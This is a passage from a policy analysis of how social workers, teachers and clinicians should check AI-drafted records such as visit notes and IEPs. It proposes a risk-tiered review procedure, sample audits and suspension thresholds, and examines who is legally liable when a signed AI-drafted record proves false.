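The reply assumes that the errors are equally harmful, though. A worker who writes from memory at nine in the evening mostly leaves things out. She is unlikely to record suicidal thoughts that the client never mentioned, which an AI tool has done. The next worker can ask about something missing from a thin note, but has no reason to doubt a detailed false statement under a colleague's name.

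Tiredness affects how well staff check AI drafts as well as how well they write their own notes. It may affect checking more, because a tired worker can sign a draft without reading it. A council that compares AI drafts with its staff's own notes should therefore use drafts that staff have checked and signed at the end of a normal working day.

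## A review procedure, step by step, with its costs

People who sign these documents miss many errors when they read a fluent draft from top to bottom, so a school or council needs a procedure that directs them to particular statements and shows them what the draft left out. The procedure below is a proposal. Experiments, mostly outside schools and social work, support some of its steps, and the others are based on reasoning about the errors that AI tools make.

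### Sort records by consequence

A team can decide how much checking a record needs by asking how the person it describes could be affected if someone acted on it.

| Level | Examples | Review |
|---|---|---|
| High | Court reports, risk and capacity assessments, eligibility evaluations, an IEP's goals and services | Every step below, about 20 minutes |
| Medium | Visit notes on open cases, present levels in an IEP | Fact list, then source checks on damaging statements, about 8 minutes |
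| Low | Appointment arrangements, meetings that decide nothing about a person | One careful reading, about 3 minutes |

The minutes are assumptions for a record of a single visit or meeting, and a team should replace them with its own timings. Reviewing a long court report takes far more than 20 minutes.

A worker should move a record to the high level if she heard anything about harm, an allegation or a change in services, or if the draft mentions any of these. She needs both tests because a tool can leave out an allegation or invent one. The type of document isn't enough to go by, since the false sentence in the hypothetical case of the mother and the sofa was in a routine visit note.

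In their interim guidance for Scotland, McLaughlin and colleagues also accept that higher-risk uses need greater scrutiny. Councils that ban AI from safeguarding work also sort uses by how serious the consequences could be, but they lose its help with some of their longest documents.

### List the key facts before opening the draft

Before she opens the draft, the worker writes down five to ten things the record must contain. For the invented visit to Ellis, her list might include his words about going under the bed, the silence before he answered, the fact that his mother was within earshot, the phrase "not like before", and the hole in the door. A teacher might list the latest reading score, the parents' main worry and the services the team agreed. The list takes two or three minutes, and a worker can dictate it in the car.

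The list gives her something specific to look for, such as the hole in the door. The best evidence for this is that the AI checkers Fox and colleagues tested found more omissions when they worked from a list of facts. About a third of the improvement came from the list itself, and the rest came from requiring a separate verdict on every fact. A person should probably tick off each item too, though people may not gain as much as the software did.

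Without a checklist, readers tend to reject drafts that look wrong and accept those with less obvious faults. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) compared AI replies that clinicians had used with ones they had discarded. The used drafts averaged 0.27 errors each, against 0.69 for the discarded ones, but a few subtle faults, such as failing to direct a patient to more urgent care, were slightly more common in the used drafts. Clinicians had used only 132 drafts, so that difference amounts to one or two messages.

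Writing the list also commits the worker to her own account before she sees the tool's, and the evidence on whether that protects her judgement is mixed. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024), 150 members of the public in Spain judged three criminal cases with help from a supposed AI system that was wrong about one of them. In that case, 66.2% of those who gave a verdict before seeing the AI's were right, compared with 36.8% of those who gave theirs afterwards. But once the people who had judged first saw the AI's verdict and could confirm or change their own, only 43.2% made the right choice, against 34.2% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. In the two cases where the AI was right, judging first made people less accurate.

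The worker should therefore keep the list beside the draft while she reads. If the two disagree, she should check the recording, because she may have misremembered.

The results of other experiments also conflict. *To Trust or to Think* (2021) found that making people think before accepting an AI's advice reduced overreliance more than explaining the advice did, but mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites a study in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, a task close to child protection. In that study, three interventions of this kind failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that people often find the most effective interventions frustrating. Some staff will therefore skip the list unless it stays short.

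### Check the most damaging statements against the source

Nobody has time to check every sentence of every note. The signer should take the statements that would do most harm if they were false and trace each one to the source material:

- **Identity:** who said it, and whom it is about.
- **Allegations:** who made them, in what words, and whether that person saw the event.
- **Risk:** warnings, and also reassurances such as "no concerns".
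- **Negations:** "denied", "not", "never".
- **Dates:** when something happened, and whether it has happened yet.
- **Quotations:** word for word.
- **Services and minutes:** against what the team agreed.

Measurements support some items on the list. Fox and colleagues tell doctors to check five things closely in an AI-drafted note: allergies and medication, any physical examination, the patient's identity, the diagnosis the doctor gave aloud, and plans that the note records as done. In their audit, 46 findings involved a plan or an option written up as something that had happened, and they graded 44 of these critical. Allegations, quotations and service minutes are on the list because errors in them can cause harm, as they did to the father in *Re A* and the deaf girl in Los Angeles.

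To check a statement from a recorded visit, the worker searches the transcript for the passage and plays half a minute of audio around it, because the transcript alone won't show whether the software misheard. If each check takes a minute, eight statements take eight minutes. The effort matters because in five studies with 731 participants that *AI Watchdog* cites, explanations reduced overreliance only when checking them was easier than doing the task without help. A product that links each sentence to its moment in the recording is therefore worth paying more for.

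The reviewer's experience may matter too. *Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* describes an audit of 50 AI drafts, one of which recorded a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of the six doctors who worked from that draft removed the error, and the least experienced doctor left it in. One error is weak evidence, but having a colleague also check new staff's high-level records is an easy precaution.

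### Delete, write the judgement, and record the checks

If a statement has no source, the signer should delete it rather than soften it. "Mother may have felt overwhelmed" is still a claim about what she felt, and later readers will tend to drop the "may". If the worker remembers something that isn't in the recording, she is the source and should write "I saw" or "she told me at the door".

She should then write the conclusion herself, using the facts she has checked. A draft's analysis can look sensible even when it is wrong, as it did in the Victorian court report's treatment of the doll. In an IEP, the team makes the equivalent decisions about goals and services.

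The last step is a short statement of what she checked:

> I drafted this with AI from a recording. I checked Ellis's words and Kayleigh's answers about violence against the audio. The part about the door comes from my own observation. I read the rest once.

This statement shows which sentences she traced and which she only read, so a later reader learns much more from it than from a box labelled "I have reviewed this note". The case for deleting, judging and recording in this way rests on reasoning, though there is some evidence that people rely less on automation when they expect to be held accountable for the result.

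### Published guidance

The professional advice published in 2025 and 2026 is broadly consistent with these steps but much less specific. The British Association of Social Workers' *Generative AI and Social Work Practice Guidance* (2025) advises members to check AI output carefully and exercise professional judgement. That advice doesn't specify how long to spend or which sentences to check. McLaughlin and colleagues recommend continuing risk assessment and an oversight group with expertise from several disciplines. They also point to a readiness checklist, but it is meant to help organisations decide whether to adopt a tool, and covers matters such as governance, leadership and data quality. Research in Practice produced no AI resources for practitioners in its project for England's Department for Education because the technology was changing so quickly.

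Ariana Aboulafia of CDT recommends that American school districts consult their lawyers and adopt policies that cover IDEA and privacy law, according to Government Technology. Of the published advice described here, the five places that Fox and colleagues list for doctors come closest to a working checklist. BASW's *Social workers risk legal action over AI inaccuracies* (2026) reports that the Ada Lovelace Institute has called for research into how much oversight these tools need.

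### Flawed records in 1,000 notes a month

If a council drafts 1,000 notes a month with AI and 31.3% of the drafts contain a failure, as in the August 2026 audit of medical tools, 313 drafts would be flawed. The table shows how many of these would reach the files at different catch rates. It also shows the number of seriously wrong records if 5.3% of drafts contain a serious error, the rate the Davis physicians reported.

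| Share of flawed drafts that signers correct (assumed) | Flawed records filed | Seriously wrong records filed |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 209 | 35 |
| Half | 157 | 27 |
| 60% | 125 | 21 |
| 90% | 31 | 5 |

The lower two rates are close to what doctors achieved in experiments. The others are assumptions, and so is applying any of the rates to social workers or teachers. A rate near 90% may be possible for some kinds of draft. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI in clinical documentation, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. Such notes are easier to check than summaries because every sentence should match something somebody said.

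The table is also optimistic because it assumes each flawed draft has one error. The audit found about 1.5 distinct errors per flawed note. If half the flawed drafts had one error and half had two, and signers caught each error independently, a 60% catch rate would leave about 163 flawed records instead of 125. A 90% catch rate would leave about 45.

### Where checking cancels the saving

The time saved on a record is the time it takes to write it by hand, minus the time spent running the tool and checking and correcting its draft. If those steps take as long as writing by hand, the tool saves no time.

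For short records, extra checking can quickly use up the time saved by AI drafting. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026) describes a study of 332 physicians whose time in notes fell from 5.1 to 4.2 minutes per note, and another in which clinicians saved about 46 seconds per patient but did more work after hours. These figures already include whatever checking the doctors did, so one more minute per note would wipe out the gain. In simulations that O'Kane and colleagues reviewed, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each draft. Long records leave much more time for checking. The Swindon pilot saved 2.5 hours on writing up each adult care assessment, so staff could spend another hour checking and still save 1.5 hours.

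The next table applies this to the same 1,000 notes. All the figures are assumptions, in minutes per note.

| Level | Notes a month | Writing by hand | Running the tool | Checking | Saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 100 | 45 | 2 | 20 | 23 |
| Medium | 300 | 20 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Low | 600 | 6 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

Writing the notes by hand would take 235 hours a month. With AI and the checks, they take 137 hours, a saving of 98. If staff spent the full 20 minutes checking each of the 1,000 notes, the total would be 367 hours, 132 more than writing them by hand. AI saves time only if checking averages less than about 12 minutes per note.

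Using the tool for the 600 low-level notes saves only 10 hours in total, and one extra minute of checking per note would eliminate that saving. A team could reasonably write these notes by hand and use the tool only for longer records.

Skimming every note for three minutes would take 50 hours a month, 53 fewer than the checks in the table. If skimming caught 60% of flawed records and the checks caught 90%, the additional 53 hours would keep 94 more flawed records out of the files, at about 34 minutes of extra checking each. Correcting one false sentence after a child protection conference would probably take much longer.

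### Sample audits

The catch rates above are guesses until someone audits a sample of signed records. In the audit, reviewers who didn't sign the records compare each one in a random selection with its source material. According to Fox and colleagues, NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* requires organisations that adopt the tools to carry out continuing audits of this kind.

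The sample can be small. As in the test before adoption, if 5% of records contain a serious error, a random sample of about 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one (for 59 records, 1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95). Finding none in 60 suggests that the true rate is below about 5%. That is weak assurance, since at 1,000 notes a month, a 5% rate means 50 notes with serious errors. If the true rate were 1%, a sample of 59 would include no serious errors more than half the time.

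Auditors miss errors too. If they notice only half of the serious ones, they need 119 records to have the same 95% chance of finding one. They also need a written definition of "serious". Fox and colleagues found that two AI models grading the importance of the same details agreed barely more than expected by chance (a kappa of 0.18), while two models given written rules agreed fairly well (0.66). In a study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly on whether flagged errors were genuine.

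A random 60 from the whole month would include only about six high-level records. Drawing the 60 from the high-level records alone, spread over a quarter, would be better, with a smaller sample from the rest. Two reviewers spending half an hour each per record would need 60 hours a quarter for the 60 records, or 20 a month, which reduces the monthly saving from 98 hours to 78.

AI can screen more records than people can. Fox and colleagues spent about $530 on model calls to audit 565 notes, less than a dollar each. Their method sends every transcript and note to two AI companies, so a council would need data agreements with both. AI checkers are still weak at finding omissions. AI could help auditors choose extra records to examine, but it should not affect which records are in the random sample.

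### Planted errors

An audit shows which errors reached the files. A team can also measure its catch rate directly by planting errors in drafts and counting how many the signers find, as airport security does with fake images of weapons. The planted errors should include omissions as well as false statements.

Putting a false allegation in a real family's draft would be dangerous, even if the software removed it before filing, because the worker who read it might later half remember it as true. It is safer to have pairs of staff act out and record a visit, then each review an altered draft under normal conditions, at the end of a working day. They will know it is a test and probably try harder, so the result is likely an upper limit on what they catch in real work.

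If ten workers each review four drafts, with one error planted in each draft, and together find 24 of the 40 errors, the team's catch rate is 60%, with a plausible range of 45% to 74%. That is enough to check whether the assumptions in the tables are reasonable, but four drafts are too few to judge an individual worker.

### When to suspend a tool

An organisation should set the limits for suspending a tool before it sees any results, because staff who depend on the tool will find reasons to keep it. One option is to limit how many records in an audit of 60 can be seriously wrong. The table shows how often two such limits would trigger a suspension.

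| True share of seriously wrong records | Suspend at two or more | Suspend at three or more |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 12% | 2% |
| 5% | 81% | 58% |
| 10% | 99% | 95% |

A limit of two is better for high-level records. If the true error rate were 1%, quarterly audits would trigger an unnecessary suspension about once in two years, and staff would have to write by hand for a few weeks. A limit of three would miss a 5% error rate in four out of ten audits.

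Some errors in a signed record, such as an invented allegation or an invented report of suicidal thoughts, should trigger a suspension without waiting for an audit. The suspension need only cover the affected template or type of record, and should last until the organisation knows how the error arose and who else's records might contain one like it. Reviewers should compare the record with the tool's first draft, since a worker may have introduced the error. Before lifting the suspension, staff should rerun the recorded test conversations and check that the fault has gone.

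### Protected time

In the example, checking takes 103 hours a month, about two-thirds of a full-time post. If managers count only the time the tool saves and fill it with extra visits, staff will check less. CASCAIDr points out that human oversight is work and uses up scarce capacity. In the survey of social workers' hours that Research in Practice cites, 32% spent no time on reflective practice in a typical week, so unprotected review time will probably disappear too.

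The simplest protection is to include checking in the workload formula, adding 20 minutes for each high-level record when a manager allocates cases. A worker should also be able to leave a draft unsigned overnight without missing a deadline. This may require reducing the backlog before introducing the tool.

### How review turns into box-ticking

Even a good procedure weakens as people get used to it. Fox and colleagues report that delegates at a workshop held by the UK's medicines regulator described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. An organisation can detect this from the software's logs if it collects them.

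| Measure | How it decays | What appears in the data |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting | Staff mark more records as low-level | The low-level share rises, and words such as "police" or "bruise" turn up in it |
| Fact list | Staff write it after reading the draft | Lists have later timestamps than drafts and contain nothing the drafts lack |
| Source checks | Staff report checks they didn't make | The log shows that nobody played the audio |
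| Deleting unsupported text | Staff accept drafts whole | More notes go through unchanged |
| Own judgement | Staff reuse a paragraph | The same wording appears for different families |
| Statement of checks | Staff paste a stock line | Every note has it, including those signed within seconds |
| Sample audit | Reviewers go easy on colleagues | Audits find nothing, but staff still miss planted errors |
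| Planted errors | Staff learn the usual ones | Catch rates rise only for familiar types |
| Suspension limit | Reviewers regrade errors as minor | Counts keep stopping one short of the limit |
| Protected time | Visits fill it | Staff sign most notes in the evening |

Some of these signs are easier to judge against an expected number. The Davis physicians found omissions in 18% of their drafts, so a team that checks 100 drafts against honestly written fact lists should find something missing in roughly 18. If it finds omissions in only two, it is probably copying the lists from the drafts. Audits can also find suspiciously few errors. If 5% of drafts have a serious error and signers catch 60% of these, 2% of signed records will be seriously wrong. The chance that four audits in a row, each of 60 records, would include no such errors is then less than 1%, so the likelier explanation for four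 clean audits is that the auditors are missing errors.

Editing data needs more care. *Consumer-to-Clinical Language Shifts in Ambient AI Draft Notes and Clinician-Finalized Documentation* (2026) sorted 207 clinicians by how they edited and found four who accepted drafts almost unchanged. Those four are easy to spot, but someone who changes a word or two and signs without checking anything would look like a light editor. The normal amount of editing also differs by type of work. Ear, nose and throat specialists in Taylor's pilot changed 34.4% of the words in a typical note, while family doctors changed 8.3%. A manager should therefore compare a team with its own past figures for the same kind of record.

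Staff who know that managers track audio playback can leave a recording running without listening to it. If a team's logs look wrong, the manager should have someone check ten of the team's records against the source before deciding whether the cause is carelessness, a caseload that leaves no time for checking, or a tool that has improved.

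## Signing: who answers when the record is wrong

Even with good checks, some false records will be filed. The person who signed one may have to answer to their employer, a professional regulator or a court. The employer, the software supplier and the public body that chose the tool may also have to answer, under different rules. Courts and regulators have so far applied very little of this law to AI-drafted records, so much of what lawyers and professional bodies say about liability is still untested.

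### The signer and the professional regulator

Social Work England can warn, restrict, suspend or strike off a social worker. Its professional standards require clear, accurate and up-to-date records, and procedures such as Islington Council's *Artificial intelligence (AI) in adult social care* apply those standards to AI. BASW tells its members that accountability for using AI output "ultimately sits with you as the social worker", though it also expects employers who supply the tools to provide training. *The use of AI in social work and social care* (Blackmore, 2026), a presentation by one of Social Work England's directors, similarly states that social workers should be responsible for the accuracy of their case recordings.

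Neither Social Work England nor any American licensing board appears to have published a decision about an AI-drafted record. The headline in Professional Social Work, "Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies", refers to a warning from researchers, not a case. BASW has reported action against social workers over unchecked AI notes, but without published findings, other workers can't learn from those cases how much checking would have been enough. The lack of published decisions doesn't show that harm is rare. Sleep, Maitra and colleagues (2025), in *AI is being used in social services*, point out that many harmful systems never get the publicity the Victorian child protection case did.

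The nearest published decisions concern copying and pasting. Community Care's *Social worker suspended for copying and pasting information between DoLS forms* describes a man who assessed whether care homes and hospitals could lawfully confine people who lacked the capacity to consent. He reused passages in eight people's forms. Several forms recorded that the person had answered "I've no idea" to one question and shrugged at another, and the panel found it "inconceivable" that they had all responded identically. A colleague recognised her own prose in his forms, and an audit found the rest of the copying.

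The panel accepted that the council had a large backlog, but still found him dishonest, irresponsible and reckless, and suspended him for 12 months. He had admitted that the information was wrong and that copying it saved him time. His colleague told the hearing that copying wasn't improper in itself, provided the text fitted the person.

A regulator could apply that reasoning to an AI draft, since a shrug that a language model invented is as false as one copied from another person's form. But the finding of dishonesty might not carry over. The English test for dishonesty considers what the person knew or believed, and then whether ordinary decent people would call the conduct dishonest. The man with the copied forms knew where his text came from, whereas a worker who signs an unread draft may believe it is accurate. A true statement of what she checked would help protect her, but writing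 "checked against the audio" without playing it would put her in a worse position, because she would be lying about her own conduct.

Carelessness can lead to proceedings even without dishonesty. In May, Social Work England (2026) published a case file listing a concern that a social worker had copied and pasted previous work instead of making a detailed or updated child protection enquiry. The regulator classed this, with several other concerns, as a possible lack of competence or capability. Failing to check AI drafts month after month would probably fit the same category.

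In the United States, state boards license social workers, and their rules vary. Under the National Association of Social Workers' code of ethics, which many boards and courts refer to, members should take reasonable steps to keep records accurate. According to *AI Use is Rising Among Social Workers and Their Clients* (2026), an article in the association's magazine, Social Work Advocates, social workers also have a duty to comply with emerging ethical standards on AI. Taking "reasonable steps" is a less strict standard than ensuring accuracy, but no published ruling sets out what it requires of someone checking an AI draft.

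### The signer in court

An American parent who loses custody of a child because of a false report can sue the social worker personally under Section 1983, a federal law that allows claims against state and local officials who violate constitutional rights. The parent usually has to show more than a mistake, because the Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that carelessness alone does not violate the right to due process. In *Hardwick v. County of Orange* (2017), the Ninth Circuit refused immunity to social workers accused of using lies and invented evidence to keep a girl from her mother. Some courts also allow claims over an official's reckless false statements.

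A parent suing over an AI draft would therefore have to argue that the worker was reckless to sign it without reading it. The argument looks stronger if the worker knew the tool fabricated information, for instance because she had seen it happen or been warned in training. If she read the draft once and missed a plausible but false sentence, a court would more likely call that negligence.

In the English family courts, someone who signs a statement of truth without honestly believing its contents can face proceedings for contempt of court. A social worker who never read a paragraph has a poor basis for claiming to believe it, but no published ruling applies the rule to an AI-drafted social work statement.

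Judges have dealt firmly with lawyers. Baggs (2026), in *Sanctions Frameworks for AI-Related Misconduct*, describes three English cases:

- In *Ayinde*, a trainee barrister cited cases that didn't exist, and the court ruled that her conduct was serious enough to justify contempt proceedings.
- In *Al-Haroun*, a solicitor relied on research that his client had done with AI, without checking it, and ended up before his regulator.
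- In May 2026, a judge publicly admonished the law firm Pinsent Masons over legal references that AI had invented. When the court queried them, the firm sent a second letter that AI had also drafted.

Baggs argues that the same principles apply to other professions, including teaching, whose regulator in England could take up a case of misused AI. The solicitor's case is the closest to social work, because he trusted work that somebody else had produced and the judges did not accept that as an excuse. But a lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes, while a social worker who wants to check what a mother said may find that the software has deleted the recording. A court or tribunal ought to give that difference some weight.

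### The employer

Employers have more money than their staff and control the training, the caseload and the software, so families have good reason to sue them. In the UK, an employer is generally liable for its employees' negligence at work, but a family has to show that somebody owed them a duty of care, which is difficult in child protection. In 2005 the House of Lords ruled that professionals investigating suspected abuse owed no duty of care to parents they had wrongly suspected. In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled that a council does not take on a duty to protect a child from abuse merely by investigating or monitoring the family. A false note that casts suspicion on an innocent parent or hides the abuse of a child can therefore do serious damage without giving anyone a claim in negligence.

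Families have two better routes. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, they can claim that a council interfered unlawfully with their family life. Under data protection law, the council must keep personal data accurate, and anyone who suffers damage from its failure to do so can seek compensation. Both claims are normally against the council, not the social worker. The Victorian regulator likewise found the department, not the worker, in breach of privacy law.

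English officials also put much of the responsibility on organisations. In the announcement of the November 2026 guidance by the Department of Health and Social Care, Isabelle Trowler, the chief social worker at the Department for Education, said that organisations "must take responsibility for governing, implementing and supporting its use". The guidance is non-statutory, so ignoring it doesn't by itself break the law, though an inspector or judge may ask why an organisation did. According to a briefing by VODG, an association of charities that support disabled people, the Care Quality Commission, which inspects care providers, considers them accountable for decisions about people whether or not an AI tool was involved. The commission doesn't approve AI products, so providers can't cite its approval of a tool they bought.

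West Midlands Police included an AI-invented event in an intelligence report before a football match, and its chief constable retired in January 2026 after the home secretary said she had lost confidence in him. The invented event was one of several failings, and the consequences were political, so the episode sets no legal precedent. Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), a law firm's commentary, uses the incident to show how one such error can undermine a whole decision.

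American law makes it harder to hold the employer liable. A city or county is not liable under Section 1983 simply because it employs someone who violated a person's rights. The Supreme Court ruled in *Monell* (1978) that the violation must come from the government's own policy or custom, and in *City of Canton v. Harris* (1989) that inadequate training counts only if it shows deliberate indifference to people's rights. A county that gave staff a drafting tool, knew from its own audits that the tool invented allegations, and neither warned staff nor fixed it would come close to meeting that standard. A county that never ran an audit might escape liability because it didn't know, which gives a cautious lawyer a perverse reason to advise against auditing, although deliberately avoiding the evidence could itself look like indifference.

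### The school district

IDEA, the federal special education law, requires the district to provide an appropriate education, and parents bring their case against the district, not the teacher who drafted the plan. If they win, a hearing officer or judge can order extra teaching to make up for what the child missed, or repayment of private school fees, but not ordinary damages. Parents can also complain to the state education agency, which normally has 60 days to decide and doesn't require them to have a lawyer. The teacher may still face discipline from the district or a licensing board.

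No court appears to have ruled on whether an AI-drafted IEP was adequate. A hearing officer may already have faced the question, since hearing officers decide many more cases than courts do and their decisions are harder for outsiders to search.

The Utah case over an attorney's invented citations, *Wilkes v. Canyons School*, was not about an AI-drafted plan either. According to Zirkel's update in NASET, the child had autism, and his progress had stalled in grades 3 to 5. When he moved to middle school, his district ended his special education over his parents' objections and gave him a Section 504 plan instead. They later sought a remedy going back to grade 3. The law allowed two years, and the false citations were in their argument for going further back. The court rejected that argument, so the family lost the older part of its claim. The court also dismissed the parents' attempt to use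 Section 1983 to enforce IDEA, because IDEA has its own enforcement procedure.

Hearing officers will probably apply the ordinary rules to a future dispute over an AI-drafted plan. Neither IDEA nor its regulations prohibit using software to draft plans. When parents complain about how a school produced a plan, a hearing officer can find for them only if the fault deprived the child of an appropriate education or educational benefit, or significantly impeded the parents' part in the decision. Proof that a chatbot wrote the goals would not be enough. Parents would need to show, for instance, that their child had already met a target, or that the team refused to discuss a placement the software had filled in. In most states they also carry the burden of proof. Evidence of AI use would still help them by giving them a reason to ask the teacher where each goal came from.

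### The software supplier

The family has no contract with the AI company, and the customer's contract usually protects the company. OpenAI's December 2024 terms for individual American users require them to evaluate output for accuracy, with human review where appropriate. The terms forbid using output about a person for purposes that could have a legal or material effect on that person, and list educational and medical decisions among the examples. They also cap the company's liability at $100 or what the user paid over the previous 12 months, whichever is greater. A teacher who pastes a ChatGPT draft into an IEP under these terms has probably broken them, and could recover almost nothing from OpenAI if the draft was wrong.

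Districts and councils can negotiate better terms, though small buyers may have little bargaining power. They could require the supplier to publish its error rate, give notice before changing the model, keep the audio for an agreed period and pay for correcting records if a fault in the product affects many files. In the UK, courts can strike out an unreasonable exclusion of liability in a company's standard terms, but that helps the customer, not the family. Under data protection law, the supplier is liable to the family only if it broke its own legal duties or ignored the customer's instructions.

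In 2024, the Texas attorney general reached a settlement with Pieces Technologies over its accuracy claims. The Texas company sold hospitals software that drafts clinical notes and summaries, and advertised a severe hallucination rate of less than one in 100,000. The attorney general alleged that this figure was probably inaccurate and might have deceived hospitals. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to disclose how it measures accuracy. The settlement did not determine that any particular note was wrong or compensate any patient.

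It is still unclear whether a supplier can be held directly liable to the person harmed. In 2024 a federal judge in California allowed job applicants to pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, whose software screens candidates, on the theory that it acted as the employers' agent. The ruling did not decide whether the software discriminated. A family could try the same theory against a company whose tool drafts assessments, although a tool that drafts for a human signer is further from making the decision than one that screens out applicants.

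A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product, so people harmed by a defect in it can seek compensation from its maker without proving negligence. The directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It covers injury, including medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. Losing a school service or facing an unjustified investigation wouldn't count by itself. The directive does not apply in Great Britain.

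### The public body that chose the tool

The employer often chooses the software, but a state agency, a regional buyer or a central government team may choose it for many employers, as Supply Ontario did for doctors. In that case, the legal question is whether the public body examined the tool properly before using it on the public.

In Britain, the strongest precedent is *Bridges* (2020), about facial recognition cameras. The Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken its duty to consider equality because it had not taken reasonable steps to find out whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant didn't have to prove that it was. The supplier had kept its training data confidential, but the court held that this did not excuse the police. A council choosing a summarising tool has the same duty. Rickman has published evidence that one model described women's needs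 less fully than men's, along with the code for repeating the test, so a council would struggle to explain why it had never checked.

A US federal court has also ruled against a state over its choice of method. In *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), the judge found that Idaho's formula for setting care budgets for adults with developmental disabilities was so unreliable that it violated due process. The ruling was against the state, not the assessors who filled in the forms. But Idaho's formula produced budgets directly, and a state could argue that its drafting software only suggests words and that a professional decides.

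### Whether the signature puts the blame in the wrong place

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can absorb blame in a similar way, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who had little practice at flying by hand at high altitude, stalled the plane. Public accounts concentrated on their errors, though airlines and manufacturers had designed a cockpit in which pilots rarely needed to fly by hand until something went wrong.

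Social workers who sign records are in a similar position. They didn't choose the tool, write its template, decide when to delete the audio or set their own caseloads, and they may not have had training. In the 2025 survey summarised in Social Work England's *The emerging use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in social work*, 86% of respondents who graduated in the past five years said their education had not specifically prepared them for AI. The survey covered only 155 social workers in total, so the figure is rough. The same summary says it isn't always clear whether the worker, the manager or the software's developer is responsible for AI output. According to Eichler (2026), Ada Lovelace Institute researchers warned that social workers may carry disproportionate risk for AI errors.

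Measured catch rates strengthen this argument. Suppose a social worker signs 40 AI drafts a month, 5% of them contain a serious error, and she catches half of those errors, about the same share doctors caught in one experiment. She will file about one seriously wrong record a month (40 × 0.05 × 0.5), even though she catches errors about as well as those doctors did. A regulator that disciplined people for each serious error would eventually discipline nearly everyone who used the tool.

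The case for one named signer is still good. If five people share responsibility, each can blame the others, and the family may find that nobody can explain the sentence that harmed them, much as the council in *Re A* could not explain its contradictory entries. Unlike the supplier and the manager, the worker was in the room, and only the worker can remove a false remark before it causes harm. Expecting to be held accountable may also make people check more carefully. Social workers already answered for their handwritten notes, including those written late at night from memory, and nobody proposes to excuse them because a manager gave them too many cases.

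Both arguments are partly right, because "responsible" can mean two things. It can mean being able to explain what the record is based on and correct it. A named person should be able to do this, and only the signer can. It can also mean facing punishment or paying compensation, and that should fall on whoever could realistically have prevented the error. The table is a proposal for applying this rule.

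| What went wrong | Who could have prevented it | Who should answer for it |
|---|---|---|
| The worker had time to check but signed within seconds | The worker | The worker, through supervision or discipline |
| The worker followed the review procedure and missed a plausible invention | Nobody reliably | The employer, which accepted the tool's error rate |
| The software deleted the audio before she could check it | The employer, through its settings or contract | The employer |
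| An update made the tool write "no concerns" on topics nobody raised | The supplier, and the employer if it didn't retest | Both |
| The worker used a personal chatbot despite a clear ban and an approved alternative | Mostly the worker | The worker to her regulator, the employer to the family |

Some decisions so far fit the rule better than others. Victoria's regulator and IDEA both place legal responsibility on the organisation. Professional discipline is different because Social Work England registers people, not councils or software companies. The panel that suspended the man with the copied forms could hear evidence about the backlog but could not sanction the council for it. Elish's concern therefore applies most strongly to professional discipline. A regulator could reduce the problem by asking in every such case what training, time and access to source material the worker had before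 deciding whether they fell below the standard.

Regulators disagree about how much to specify in advance. Social Work England's *Exploring AI in social work practice* (2026) describes a May 2026 roundtable on whether guidance could prevent AI problems from becoming disciplinary cases. Some participants worried that detailed rules would contradict the principle that social workers answer for their own use of AI, and that the technology would soon overtake the rules. Some preferred a few lasting principles. Broad principles are reasonable for choosing a tool, but a worker facing discipline needs to know whether reading a note once was enough. A rule that signers must check allegations and quotations against the source would still make sense after several changes of software.

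### What AI laws add

The European Union's AI Act is the most detailed law on human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design systems the Act classes as high-risk so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These duties answer part of Elish's objection, because a council in an EU country could not name a signer and leave her without time or training.

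However, the duties may not apply to most drafting tools. The list of high-risk uses includes systems that assess what level of education a person should receive or evaluate eligibility for essential public benefits and services, but it doesn't include child protection notes. Article 6 also exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already completed, or prepare for an assessment, unless they profile people. A supplier could argue that this exemption covers a transcription tool, but the argument is weaker if the tool also suggests needs or eligibility.

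These obligations were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses. The Act covers councils and schools in EU countries, such as Ireland, but not British or American ones using the tools in their own countries.

Britain has no general AI statute. Its closest rule is in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision counts as solely automated if there was "no meaningful human involvement", and the people affected then get extra safeguards, including the right to have a human intervene. If an official approves an AI recommendation without reading it, the person affected could argue that the official's signature did not amount to meaningful involvement. The rule concerns decisions, so it would rarely cover an ordinary visit note.

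Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required organisations to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination and to carry out impact assessments of high-risk systems. Legislators delayed its start from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, SB 26-189, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The new law covers automated technology that materially influences important decisions in fields including education and health care. Organisations must tell people that they use it, explain adverse outcomes and offer a human review. The law might cover an AI summary that shaped a refusal, but probably not one that a professional checked and rewrote. The attorney general enforces the law, and families can't sue under it.

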